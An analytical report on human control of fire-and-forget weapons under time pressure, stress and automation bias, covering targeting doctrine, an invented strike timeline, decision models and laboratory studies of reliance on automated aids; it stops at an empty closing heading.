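# Human control of fire-and-forget weapons under time pressure, stress and automation bias

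## What the operator decides, and when

A fire-and-forget weapon is a munition that guides itself to its target after launch with no further input from the operator, the person who releases it. Some anti-tank missiles work this way, as do many air-to-air missiles and satellite-guided bombs. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), a paper by a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces the idea to an American air-dropped torpedo that homed on the sound of German submarines in 1943. The crew can take cover or turn to another target as soon as the weapon has left the launcher, but they can no longer control what it does.

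Control over the strike therefore depends on a judgement that somebody makes before release. Some weapons also have an abort window, the time after launch in which an operator can still call off the attack, but a pure fire-and-forget weapon has none. People often have to make the judgement quickly, and they may be in danger themselves. Much of what they know may come from a decision-support system, software that recommends targets or actions to the person deciding. To assess how well people judge in those conditions, we first need to know who decides what, and in which order.

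### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The U.S. Air Force instruction *AFI14-417* (2026) defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a suitable response to them. In deliberate targeting, staff choose, check and schedule targets, usually a day or more ahead. In dynamic targeting, forces take minutes or hours to attack targets that were found or confirmed too late for that process.

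The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets deliberate planning 72 to 96 hours before the attack. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, puts it at 24 to 96 hours. Under Air Force doctrine, staff may have to complete a dynamic attack in minutes. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, gives the more extreme case of a fighter pilot who may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range.

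Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in the timing of their steps, not in their substance, according to the U.S. Air Force. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the target is a building or a vehicle. A building that nobody cared about in the morning can become a dynamic target if an enemy commander walks into it at noon. The steps are the same on paper, but the Air Force acknowledges that planners in a hurry may give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, and may have to use whatever munition a diverted aircraft happens to carry. A check that one officer makes in ninety seconds may therefore have little in common with the check of the same name that a team makes over a day.

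Lowrance and colleagues expect dynamic targeting, the hurried kind, to become more common. They argue that in a war between large armies, vehicles will often have moved since planners last saw them, so staff will have to shift more targets from the deliberate cycle to the dynamic one. They refer to thousands of targets a day.

### The six steps of a dynamic attack

Western forces divide a dynamic attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list grew out of a 1996 speech in which the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that forces would eventually be able to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moved on the Earth's surface. The last two verbs came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The fullest public account of the steps is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the targeting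 doctrine that all American services share.

In the *find* step, a sensor picks up something that might be a target. The staff who run the sensors decide whether to discard it, keep looking, hand it to the deliberate planners or pursue it at once. In the *fix* step, they point more sensors at the object to establish what it is and exactly where, and they estimate how long it will stay open to attack. The main result is what soldiers call positive identification. In a note to the alliance's targeting doctrine, NATO (2016), Italy maintains that dynamic targeting is the only kind in which identification always takes place while the mission is being carried out. The staff therefore make the most important factual judgement under time pressure.

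*Track* means keeping the object in view. If the sensors lose it, the analysts will probably have to fix it again, because the lorry that comes out of a tunnel may not be the one that went in.

The decision to attack comes in the *target* step. Operations staff check the object against the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to civilians, pick a weapon, and put the case to an officer with the authority to approve it. All this work can make it the longest of the six steps. Which officer approves the attack depends on the target. The U.S. Air Force wants the command post with the best information and a direct line to the crew to hold the authority, but some sensitive targets need approval from above the commander of the whole force. On planned missions, the crew normally receives the authority before take-off. A crew that meets an unplanned target may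 need clearance from a controller on the ground or in a radar aircraft.

The need for speed moves that authority down the chain of command. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) describes "decentralized execution" as giving subordinates the power to decide, for flexibility and responsiveness. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, recommends that European forces change how they delegate authority if they want to target quickly and on a large scale. The chain can be as short as one aircrew. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may be able to go through all the steps alone, with a much shorter approval process.

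In the *engage* step, the operator must receive the order, understand it and release the weapon. Staff are supposed to keep checking the target's identification throughout the engagement, in case a change affects the decision. With a fire-and-forget weapon, they can still check after release, but no one can act on what they find. The next step, *assess*, is to determine whether the weapon hit the target and whether another is needed.

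All this describes how an attack should run. The detailed American manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), is restricted, and public doctrine gives only the outline. That outline also changes. The U.S. Air Force issued a revised edition of its doctrine on 1 May 2026, and its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) now stresses that dynamic targeting is a process, not a type of mission.

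### Control spread along a chain

With so many people taking part, the person who presses the button may not be the one in control. Ekelhof (2018) made this case in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, after interviewing and talking with more than fifty military practitioners and sitting in on targeting courses and exercises. Ekelhof argues that people debating human control focus on the moment of weapon release and overlook most of the decisions that matter.

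In NATO practice, the six steps all fall within the fifth phase of a longer cycle. Commanders first set objectives. Their staffs then develop a list of targets, vet the intelligence behind each one, match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm. The commander approves the list and assigns units. In the fifth phase, a unit plans and flies the mission. The last phase is an assessment of the results. One intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

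This can leave the operator little to decide. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post by Ekelhof on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. The bombs steer by satellite to coordinates that planners have approved. The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound, the computer suggests when to release them, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never sees the target, gathers intelligence about it or weighs the law. To believe that the strike is lawful, the pilot must trust superiors, the aircraft's computer and the bombs' guidance. Ekelhof concludes that control exists here but is distributed among many people, who exercise it at different times. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point traces control further back, to a weapon's designers and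 the campaign planner who authorised its use in the area.

This describes a planned strike on a fixed compound well, but it fits dynamic targeting less well. Ekelhof concentrates on deliberate targeting, believes that most of the analysis carries over, and sets aside both self-defence and the particular problems that autonomous technology raises in dynamic attacks. In a dynamic attack, the people at the start of the chain have settled general matters, such as which kinds of target are worth the risk, but they have not seen the specific target. The operator may not know much more about it, and can be the person with the least context despite having the last chance to stop the attack. Controllers brief dynamic missions on the fly and give only the information the job requires, so the operator may not even know what type of target it is, according to the ICRC post.

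### What the operator can still change after launch

The value of that last chance depends on the weapon. Some weapons need an operator to steer them to impact by radio or cable. A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that circles an area until it or its operator picks a target for it to dive into. The table compares both types with a fire-and-forget weapon.

| Weapon | With a working link | With the link lost |
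|---|---|---|
| Steered to impact | The operator can correct the aim or send the weapon into empty ground until the last few seconds. | The operator can change nothing. The weapon flies on, crashes or destroys itself, depending on its design. |
| Fire-and-forget | The operator can change nothing, because the weapon takes no commands after launch. | The same. It never needed a link. |
| Loitering | The operator can wait, pick another target or cancel the attack, and with some models can break off the dive. | The settings made before launch decide. The munition may turn back, come down, or search for a target and attack by itself. |

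Enemies jam radio links, so the cases in the right-hand column are not rare. In the bottom cell, an operator may launch a loitering munition expecting to have time to look and choose, then lose that time when the signal drops. If the munition then searches and attacks on its own, it has become an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action.

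A weapon with a human *in the loop* attacks only if a person approves, as when a loitering munition circles over a lorry and dives only after its operator confirms the lorry as the target. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it, as when a ship's air-defence system in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles while an officer watches, ready to override it. The operator of a fire-and-forget missile is in the loop until release, but neither term applies afterwards because the operator can no longer intervene.

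### A target the operator has chosen, or an area to search

People sometimes use "fire-and-forget" for two quite different acts. In one, the operator picks out a particular tank and sends a missile at it. In the other, the operator sends a weapon to search an area for anything that matches a target profile, the sensor pattern, such as a radar signal or vehicle shape, that the weapon treats as a target. Neither weapon needs help after launch. Work puts the difference in the order of events: either a person selects the target and then activates the weapon, or a person activates the weapon and the weapon selects the target. (Work also says that people often call the searching kind "loitering weapons". Many loitering munitions, though, leave the choice to an operator.)

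The order matters because it affects what the operator can know at release. An operator who fires at a chosen tank can look at the tank and the people near it, though that knowledge becomes outdated during the flight. The effect of any movement then depends on what the weapon follows. A bomb that steers to coordinates will hit whatever is there when it arrives, while a missile that homes on the vehicle's image will follow the vehicle, possibly into a village. An operator who releases a searching weapon has no specific object to look at, and has to judge everything that might match the target profile in the area during the search, including things that have not arrived yet.

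Some weapons fall between the two. Work describes an American bomb that flies to a group of armoured vehicles and scatters forty small munitions, each of which finds its own vehicle. US policy treats this as an attack on a target that a person has selected, since a person chose the group, though some readers of the policy disagree. The munitions can cover about 15 acres. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the United States developed to hunt missile launchers, could search 62 square miles, more than two thousand times as much ground. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders feared that it would attack the wrong things, and they worried more as the search area or flying time increased. A data link would have let a person intervene, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

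### What the operator sees, and what the operator trusts

An operator who has chosen a target still has to understand it. Researchers call this situational awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A missile operator might perceive a lorry with a long box on its back, understand that it is a rocket launcher preparing to fire, and project that it will drive off within two minutes. Projection is especially important with fire-and-forget weapons because the operator has to judge what the scene will be at impact from the scene at release alone.

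Software now supplies part of this awareness. Ekelhof points out that software that selects which data to show shapes how people understand the battlefield, even when a person makes every final decision. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it leads to errors of commission and omission. An error of commission means following wrong advice, as when an operator fires at a vehicle labelled "launcher" although the video plainly shows a crane. An error of omission means missing something the machine failed to flag, as when an operator overlooks an ambulance beside the target because the software drew no warning box around it.

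Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. It means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. A battery commander who once saw the software mistake a tractor for a tank might therefore dismiss its correct warning that the next vehicle is friendly. Both definitions depend on how accurate the machine is, so they are hard to apply to a single case. If a machine's advice is right 99 times in 100, an operator who follows it the one time it is wrong has made a mistake but has not necessarily shown bias.

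Confirmation bias, which can occur without a machine, is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence so that it fits what one already believes. For example, an analyst who expects launchers in a valley might see every long shape under a net as a launch tube.

These tendencies matter more if fewer people look at each target. Lowrance and colleagues propose a controller that would let detections skip human inspection when the recognition software's confidence is high enough and the commander is willing to accept the risk. A human would still have to authorise firing. That officer could then be the first person to examine a label that has already passed through several stages, with other targets waiting in a queue.

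### One attack, from sighting to impact

The following attack is invented, and so are its times.

At 14:02:00 a surveillance drone films a lorry under some trees, and software marks it as a probable rocket launcher. At 14:03:10 an analyst zooms in, sees a long box on the back and agrees. The drone's camera stays on the lorry as it drives to a farm and stops at 14:05:40. An officer in the command post checks the farm against the list of protected places, considers the risk to anyone in the house, chooses a missile team eight kilometres away, and approves the attack at 14:07:30. The order, which reaches the team at 14:07:50, consists of a position, a still picture and the word "launcher". The operator finds the lorry on the drone's video, passes its image to the missile and fires at 14:08:30. The flight takes 32 seconds at 250 metres a second, so the missile will hit at 14:09:02.

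At 14:08:41 the driver climbs up and pulls off a cover, revealing that the box is a stack of irrigation pipes. The video runs three seconds late, so the operator sees this at 14:08:44 and needs another five seconds to take it in and react. At 14:08:49 the missile has thirteen seconds left to fly, and the operator cannot intervene.

The operator could have acted on a doubt only until the weapon's release at 14:08:30. Because the video was delayed and the operator needed time to react, the driver would have had to pull off the cover by 14:08:22 to save himself.

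The whole attack took just over seven minutes, of which the operator had forty seconds. In the first seventy seconds, the software and then the analyst mistook pipes for a launcher. Others along the chain could have caught the mistake, as one would expect from Ekelhof's account. But each passed on a conclusion, and what reached the operator no longer included the uncertainty.

If the team had a missile that the operator could steer by radio and that needed six seconds to turn clear of the farm, the deadline would move from 14:08:30 to 14:08:56. An operator who reacted at 14:08:49 would then save the driver with seven seconds to spare, provided nobody was jamming the link. With a loitering munition already overhead, the operator could have kept it circling until the cover came off, but a real launcher might have used those seconds to fire. If the team had instead sent a weapon with no link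 at 13:40 to search the valley for anything shaped like a launcher, the last human decision would have come twenty-two minutes before anyone saw the lorry.

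## Why less time and an older picture produce more mistakes

In the attack on the farm lorry, the analyst misjudged the pipes, and the operator learned of the mistake too late to act on it. Haste, stress and reliance on software all make misjudgements like the analyst's more likely, for reasons psychologists have studied for decades. Even a perfect observer would have faced the operator's problem, because a scene keeps changing after the last look that can still affect the attack.

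### Deciding on less evidence

People who answer faster tend to make more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces research on this trade-off in choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took. Bumblebees and house-hunting ants show the trade-off too.

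The leading explanation is that people gather evidence piece by piece and answer once the total in favour of one option reaches a threshold. Any single piece may mislead, so when the threshold is low, two or three misleading pieces in a row can produce a wrong answer. A higher threshold allows time for misleading pieces to cancel out, but it delays the answer.

In an invented example, each glance at a lorry has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, and an analyst decides once one answer leads the other by *k* glances. The chance of a wrong decision is then 1/(1 + (0.7/0.3)^*k*). An analyst who needs a lead of one decides after a single glance and is wrong 30% of the time. A lead of two takes 3.4 glances on average and cuts the errors to 16%. A lead of four takes 9.3 glances and cuts them to 3%. Early glances reduce errors the most, so taking time from someone who already has very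 little adds the most mistakes.

The formula assumes that each glance provides new evidence. If a camera films a lorry from one angle, under the same trees, later glances mostly repeat the first, and the tenth may add almost nothing.

People seem to decide on less evidence when time is short. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, a 2022 experiment, found that people choosing between uncertain rewards settled for less evidence under time pressure, although they also took it in faster. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that people in a hurry had searched less of the X-ray image when they declared a bag clear. An officer who decides that a farmyard is clear of bystanders makes the same kind of judgement.

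The threshold may also fall during a single decision. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* models drivers deciding whether to turn left across traffic. It assumes that they need less evidence as the oncoming car gets closer, because a driver who waits to be sure loses the gap. An operator watching a launcher prepare to drive off similarly risks losing the target by waiting to be sure.

A low threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. Heitz explains that, for evidence of a given strength, one threshold earns the most reward per unit of time, and that people in experiments come close to it. The best threshold therefore depends on what counts as reward. If commanders judge operators by the launchers they destroy and nobody holds them to account for the farmers they kill, an operator who adapts well to those incentives will fire too soon.

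It is uncertain how much of this applies to targeting. Researchers typically apply the best-known version of the theory to very fast choices between two options, as *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes. An officer approving a strike has several questions to answer over several minutes, and no single running total covers them all. Heitz also reports growing doubt that the threshold alone explains the trade-off, since hurry may change how strongly the brain responds to what a person sees. The theory gives good reason to expect hurried operators to make more errors, but it can't predict how many more.

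### Noticing less under stress

People in a hurry collect less evidence, and stress can also reduce the variety of evidence they use. Easterbrook (1959), in *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, proposed that strong emotion narrows the range of cues a person uses. According to *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, a later review that quotes the paper at length, Easterbrook thought that each task had its own best range of cues. A narrower range may help someone who only has to keep a crosshair on a moving vehicle, but someone deciding whether to attack the vehicle needs to notice the house beside it, the people at the door and the absence of any soldiers.

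*Cognitive tunneling* (1983) set out to test the idea that attention narrows, rather than eyesight. If so, an operator could fail to notice an ambulance in plain view on the screen.

In *Myths of trauma memory*, Davis, Hogan and Hart (2024) find considerable support for the idea that attention narrows under emotion, but they warn that it's hard to predict what it will narrow to. Witnesses to an armed crime often remember the criminal's face poorly because they were looking at the weapon. An operator might similarly fixate on what looks like a launch tube. The analogy is loose because the paper is about memory and courtroom testimony, not split-second identification.

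Psychologists also disagree about what causes attention to narrow. Easterbrook is usually read as attributing the narrowing to arousal, the body's general state of alertness, but Sørensen and Barratt (2014), in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, point out that Easterbrook wrote of a drive to withdraw. The difference could matter for weapons. If arousal is enough, a drone crew absorbed in a chase from a safe base may narrow its attention as much as a missile team under shellfire. If the cause is a wish to escape, the missile team is at much greater risk. According to the often-cited Yerkes–Dodson law, people perform best at a moderate level of arousal, so they can also be too calm to perform well.

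### Supervising instead of doing

People can also lose track of events because a machine is doing the work, even when they aren't hurried or afraid. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris had an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, take over part of a navigation task. When the program failed, people with low situational awareness took longer to make decisions. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people who only receive a machine's results process the information passively instead of working with it, as they would if they did the task themselves. Those who kept more control lost less awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved.

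Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to know what is going on when it fails. Puscas considers it unreasonable to expect supervisors to stay vigilant through long periods when nothing happens.

This applies most directly to an analyst who watches software label vehicles, or to someone supervising a loitering munition that attacks unless stopped. The operator of a fire-and-forget missile has nothing to supervise after launch, but may be out of the loop from the start. The missile team at the farm was in this position because it had done none of the analysis that produced the label "launcher".

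*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an essay by staff of a defence contractor, recommends "management by consent", which keeps the operator involved and in the loop, over "management by exception", which leaves the operator on the loop. The essay exempts situations in which almost no time remains, but those are the situations in which an operator has the least chance of catching up.

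### A model of the hurried operator

Berman (2006), in *Modeling Cognitive and Tactical Aspects in Hunter-Killer Missions*, a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, combined time pressure and stress in a mathematical model of an armed drone. The drone visits suspect sites, each holding either a valuable target, such as a rocket launcher, or a worthless object that looks like one. At each site the operator has a fixed time, the classification window *T*, to decide which it is. A planner sets the window, the number of visits and the supply of missiles. The planner also chooses whether an operator who has not decided when the window closes fires anyway (the "greedy" rule) or moves on (the "cautious" rule).

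The chance that a decision made after time *t* is correct is

*q*(*t*) = 0.5 + (*q*∞ − 0.5)(1 − e^(−*t*/*t*\*)).

At the start the operator can only guess, so the chance of a correct decision is one half. It rises towards a ceiling, *q*∞, that depends on the operator's skill, the sensor and the target. The constant *t*\* is the time the operator takes to make about 63% of the possible improvement. Berman gives an expert a ceiling of 90% and a *t*\* of 15 seconds when the normal window is one minute. This expert is right 66% of the time after 7.5 seconds, 85% after half a minute and 89% after a full minute.

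Berman's thesis models stress as a change in how the operator makes decisions. A "Balanced" operator takes half the window on average. If the window feels too short, that operator becomes either "Hasty", deciding after an eighth of it, or "Hesitant", needing the whole window on average and therefore often failing to decide at all. Berman found no adequate model of target classification under time pressure, and instead supports this with experiments on card players, shoppers and chess players. Berman doesn't say how short a window must be to cause the change, which would depend on the person.

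The table shows what the three kinds of expert do when the object is worthless. The last column is the sum of the first two because an undecided operator fires under the greedy rule.

| Operator | Decides to fire | Reaches no decision | Attacks under the greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 19% | 9% | 28% |
| Hasty | 34% | 0% | 34% |
| Hesitant | 10% | 41% | 51% |

The Hesitant operator attacks one in ten worthless objects under the cautious rule for undecided cases and one in two under the greedy rule. The choice of rule makes no difference to the Hasty operator, who always decides in time.

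Berman then compares two shooting tactics. The Persistent shooter visits each site at most once. After each shot it looks for flames or explosions, and it fires again until it sees them or uses up the missiles set aside for that site. The Random shooter picks any site, fires at most one missile there and leaves. It doesn't check the result and remembers nothing, so it may return to a target it has already destroyed.

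In one scenario, a launcher on a pickup truck is fleeing along one of five roads and will be hidden within three minutes. The drone has four missiles, each with an 80% chance of destroying what it is fired at. With the best plan for each tactic, a Balanced expert destroys the launcher 72% of the time as a Persistent shooter and 60% of the time as a Random one. The Random shooter also uses 88% of its missiles, compared with 59% for the Persistent shooter.

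Stress lowers these figures. Berman chooses a 27-second window with the greedy rule, a plan meant to work reasonably well however stress affects the operator. The Persistent shooter then succeeds 66% of the time if Balanced, 61% if Hesitant and 51% if Hasty.

With a one-minute window and four visits, the careful Balanced operator destroys the launcher about 61% of the time. An operator who classifies nothing and fires at whatever is on four of the five roads succeeds 64% of the time, and sooner. There is only one launcher, so at least three of those four missiles hit something else, which in this scenario means vehicles or farm equipment. Berman acknowledges that classifying targets can reduce this damage. But the model measures only targets destroyed, missiles used and time taken, so a wrongful attack counts only as a missile used and some seconds lost.

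That scoring has an odd result in a second scenario, in which six of eight suspect vehicles belong to an air-defence battery and the drone has twelve missiles. With two-minute windows and the greedy rule, the Hesitant operator destroys 90% of the real targets and the Balanced one 81%. The Hesitant operator does better because, under the rule, the drone fires when that operator can't decide, and most of the vehicles are real targets.

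The figures for skill and speed are assumptions chosen to illustrate the types, though field trials could supply real ones. The more serious limit for fire-and-forget weapons is that nothing in the model moves. Even the fleeing launcher stays on its road and can still be attacked if the mission runs over its three minutes. The thesis counts a missile's flight only as time used up, not as time when somebody might walk into the target area, so it can represent hurried judgements but not judgements based on an outdated picture.

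### Illustration: 200 nominations and one reviewer

A simpler calculation shows what hurried review does to a long list of targets. The numbers are invented.

Suppose a machine nominates 200 targets and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 4 through, while one who catches 40% lets 12 through. Both can truthfully report that a person checked every target, but if both approve all 180 correct nominations, about 2% of the first reviewer's approved targets are wrong, compared with about 6% of the second's.

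The calculation assumes that a reviewer's catch rate is fixed and that all errors are equally easy to catch. Both assumptions are probably wrong. Pipes that look like a launch tube to software may well look like one to a person, so the errors a reviewer is most needed to catch could be the hardest to see. A suspicious reviewer will also reject some real launchers, which the example leaves out.

The reviewer's catch rate may also depend on how often the machine errs. Suppose engineers halve the machine's errors from 20 to 10, and the reviewer, seeing fewer errors, becomes less vigilant and catches 40% of them instead of 80%. Six errors then get through, up from four before the improvement. This is an example of the automation conundrum, though vigilance might not fall this far.

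### Illustration: people who arrive after the last look

Now suppose, in another invented example, that the target really is a launcher and nobody is near it when the operator last looks. Civilians enter the area at random, at an average rate of *r* per minute. The chance that none arrives in the next *t* minutes is e^(−*rt*), so the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−*rt*).

With *r* = 0.05, or one arrival every twenty minutes on average, the chance of an arrival is about 2.5% within half a minute and 39% within ten minutes. The formula doesn't include the observer's skill, so someone who judged the original scene perfectly faces the same 39% chance as someone who got it right by luck.

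The relevant time runs from the operator's last look that could still change the outcome until impact, rather than from launch. In the attack on the farm, it was 40 seconds, eight more than the missile's flight. At this rate of arrival, there is a 3.3% chance that someone enters during that time, either unseen or too late for the operator to respond. With the missile that the operator could steer away, the time would have been 14 seconds and the chance 1.2%.

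The formula could badly understate the risk if someone took *r* from a quiet hour and applied it to a busy one. At one arrival every two minutes, the risk over half a minute is 22%, not 2.5%. People also don't arrive independently at a steady rate, because they travel in families and buses, leave work at the same time, and run towards a building that has just been hit. The formula doesn't account for people who leave again before impact, so it overstates the danger. It also leaves out the possibility that the target drives away, which makes the chance that the picture is wrong look too low.

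### More time to decide, or a later look

Together, the two illustrations show why a remedy for one failure may do nothing to fix the other. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of the machine's errors after studying a still picture for one minute, and 80% after three minutes. The camera takes the picture as the review begins, the operator fires as soon as it ends, and the missile flies for half a minute. Civilians arrive at the same rate of 0.05 per minute.

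| Time spent on each picture | Wrong nominations approved, out of 20 | Chance that someone has arrived, with no second look | The same, with a look at live video just before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 12 | 7% | 2.5% |
| Three minutes | 4 | 16% | 2.5% |

The longer review prevents eight mistaken approvals. It also more than doubles the chance that somebody has arrived, because the picture gets older while the reviewer studies it. Live video avoids this problem by showing the current scene throughout the review, but somebody could still arrive during the half-minute of flight. Only an abort window, a faster weapon or a shorter range can reduce that risk.

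An operator who uses the second look only to check for new arrivals won't catch any of the twelve mistaken approvals, because pipes that looked like a launcher a minute ago still look like one.

The last column also depends on the operator seeing everyone on the live video. An operator who is under fire and has two seconds to look may miss a child in a doorway. An abort window likewise helps only if someone is still paying attention and has time to react.

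## Laboratory experiments on automated advice and time pressure

The earlier illustration used invented rates, with reviewers catching 80% or 40% of a machine's errors. Psychologists have measured actual rates since the 1990s, mostly by giving students a computer aid that errs at moments the experimenter chooses. In the best-known experiment, students resisted only about 35% of the aid's wrong instructions.

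### Students in a simulated cockpit

The psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran that experiment and published it as "Does automation bias decision-making?" Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented it as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always correct.

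In 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

On average, participants guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain this behavior. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

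The aid nevertheless improved performance overall, as the averages in the table show.

| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Skitka gives no separate figure for the unaided group in the third row. The total implies 6.0, which makes sense because nothing prompted those students to press a wrong button.)

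The aid raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points on events it announced correctly and lowered it by about 51 points on events where it failed. If students treated a less accurate aid in the same way, the gains and losses would cancel out once it failed on about one event in five. This rough estimate assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. If each mistake the aid caused counted five times as much as one it prevented, it would have to fail on fewer than one event in twenty to do more good than harm. If killing a farmer is much worse than missing a launcher, the aid therefore has to be far more accurate than the average score suggests.

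Skitka's team then looked for remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction all made no measurable difference. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second crew members also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so the result for pairs applies best to a second reviewer who is busy with something else.

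Professional pilots make these errors too. In a simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though this comparison can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing cues they expected. If analysts do the same, asking them afterwards what they saw on the video may not reveal why they mistook a lorry for a launcher.

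*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in both novices and experts when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice could not overcome it.

### Redirecting a missile in flight

The experiment closest in subject to fire-and-forget weapons is about the Tomahawk cruise missile. Early Tomahawks flew to the target their planners had set, leaving people no decision to make after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk was meant to let an operator redirect missiles in flight or keep one circling until a target appeared. The US Navy expected up to 128 missiles in a single strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked how much of the operator's decision a computer should make.

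Researchers trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half, then gave each of them two problems on paper. In each problem, a new target had appeared, and the student had to circle the missile that should go to it. A grid showed which missiles could reach the target and how much time remained to decide. In one of the two problems, the grid also had icons showing a computer's ranking of the three candidate missiles. For half the students, this ranking was wrong because the briefing included intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account.

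Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, and were no slower when it was wrong. The ranking made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but students who received a wrong ranking made significantly more mistakes than those who received a correct one.

This result does not prove automation bias in missile control, because the students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which may have made their problem harder. A fair test would compare them with students who were given the same intelligence but no ranking. Cummings and Guerlain say that the accuracy result doesn't establish cause and effect. Their students also chose a missile for a target that somebody else had already identified, so the experiment did not test whether people would accept a false target.

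The researchers acted on the result anyway. In their next prototype, the computer listed the missiles that could reach the target but recommended none of them. They also cite Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who tested an aid that advised pilots on dealing with ice in flight. Pilots with the aid did better than pilots without it when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the current situation without recommending an action.

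### Whether hurry increases reliance

Unlike these experiments, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) compared people who had plenty of time with people who had little. Participants used an automated aid to detect targets in a simulated drone task. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when it was highly reliable and worsened it when it was not. Those with enough time tended to overrule a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, suggests that time pressure helps in this way only when the target is hard to find.

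Rieger and Manzey (2022) found no such benefit. Their participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to look for threats in X-ray images of luggage, with or without an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid's advice appeared before participants inspected the image, and time pressure lowered accuracy with or without the aid. In the other, the advice appeared after they had inspected the image, and time pressure hurt only those working without the aid. In both experiments, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

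Later researchers disagree about what Rieger and Manzey's study shows about reliance. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite it for the finding that people rely less on automation when time is critical. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, cite it as one sign that time pressure may lead to over-reliance, because participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. They disagree partly because accuracy and reliance are different measurements. A hurried screener can lose accuracy by ignoring a correct warning or by accepting a false alarm, but only accepting the false alarm is over-reliance.

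Relying more on an aid under time pressure isn't necessarily a mistake. The expert in Berman's model is right 66% of the time after 7.5 seconds and 85% of the time after 30 seconds. If the expert also had an aid that was right 80% of the time, copying it would be better than ignoring it at 7.5 seconds, but worse at 30 seconds. Rice's participants may therefore have been adapting sensibly to having less time. However, an operator who copies the aid catches none of its errors, and the operator is there to catch them.

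### The tasks compared with approving an attack

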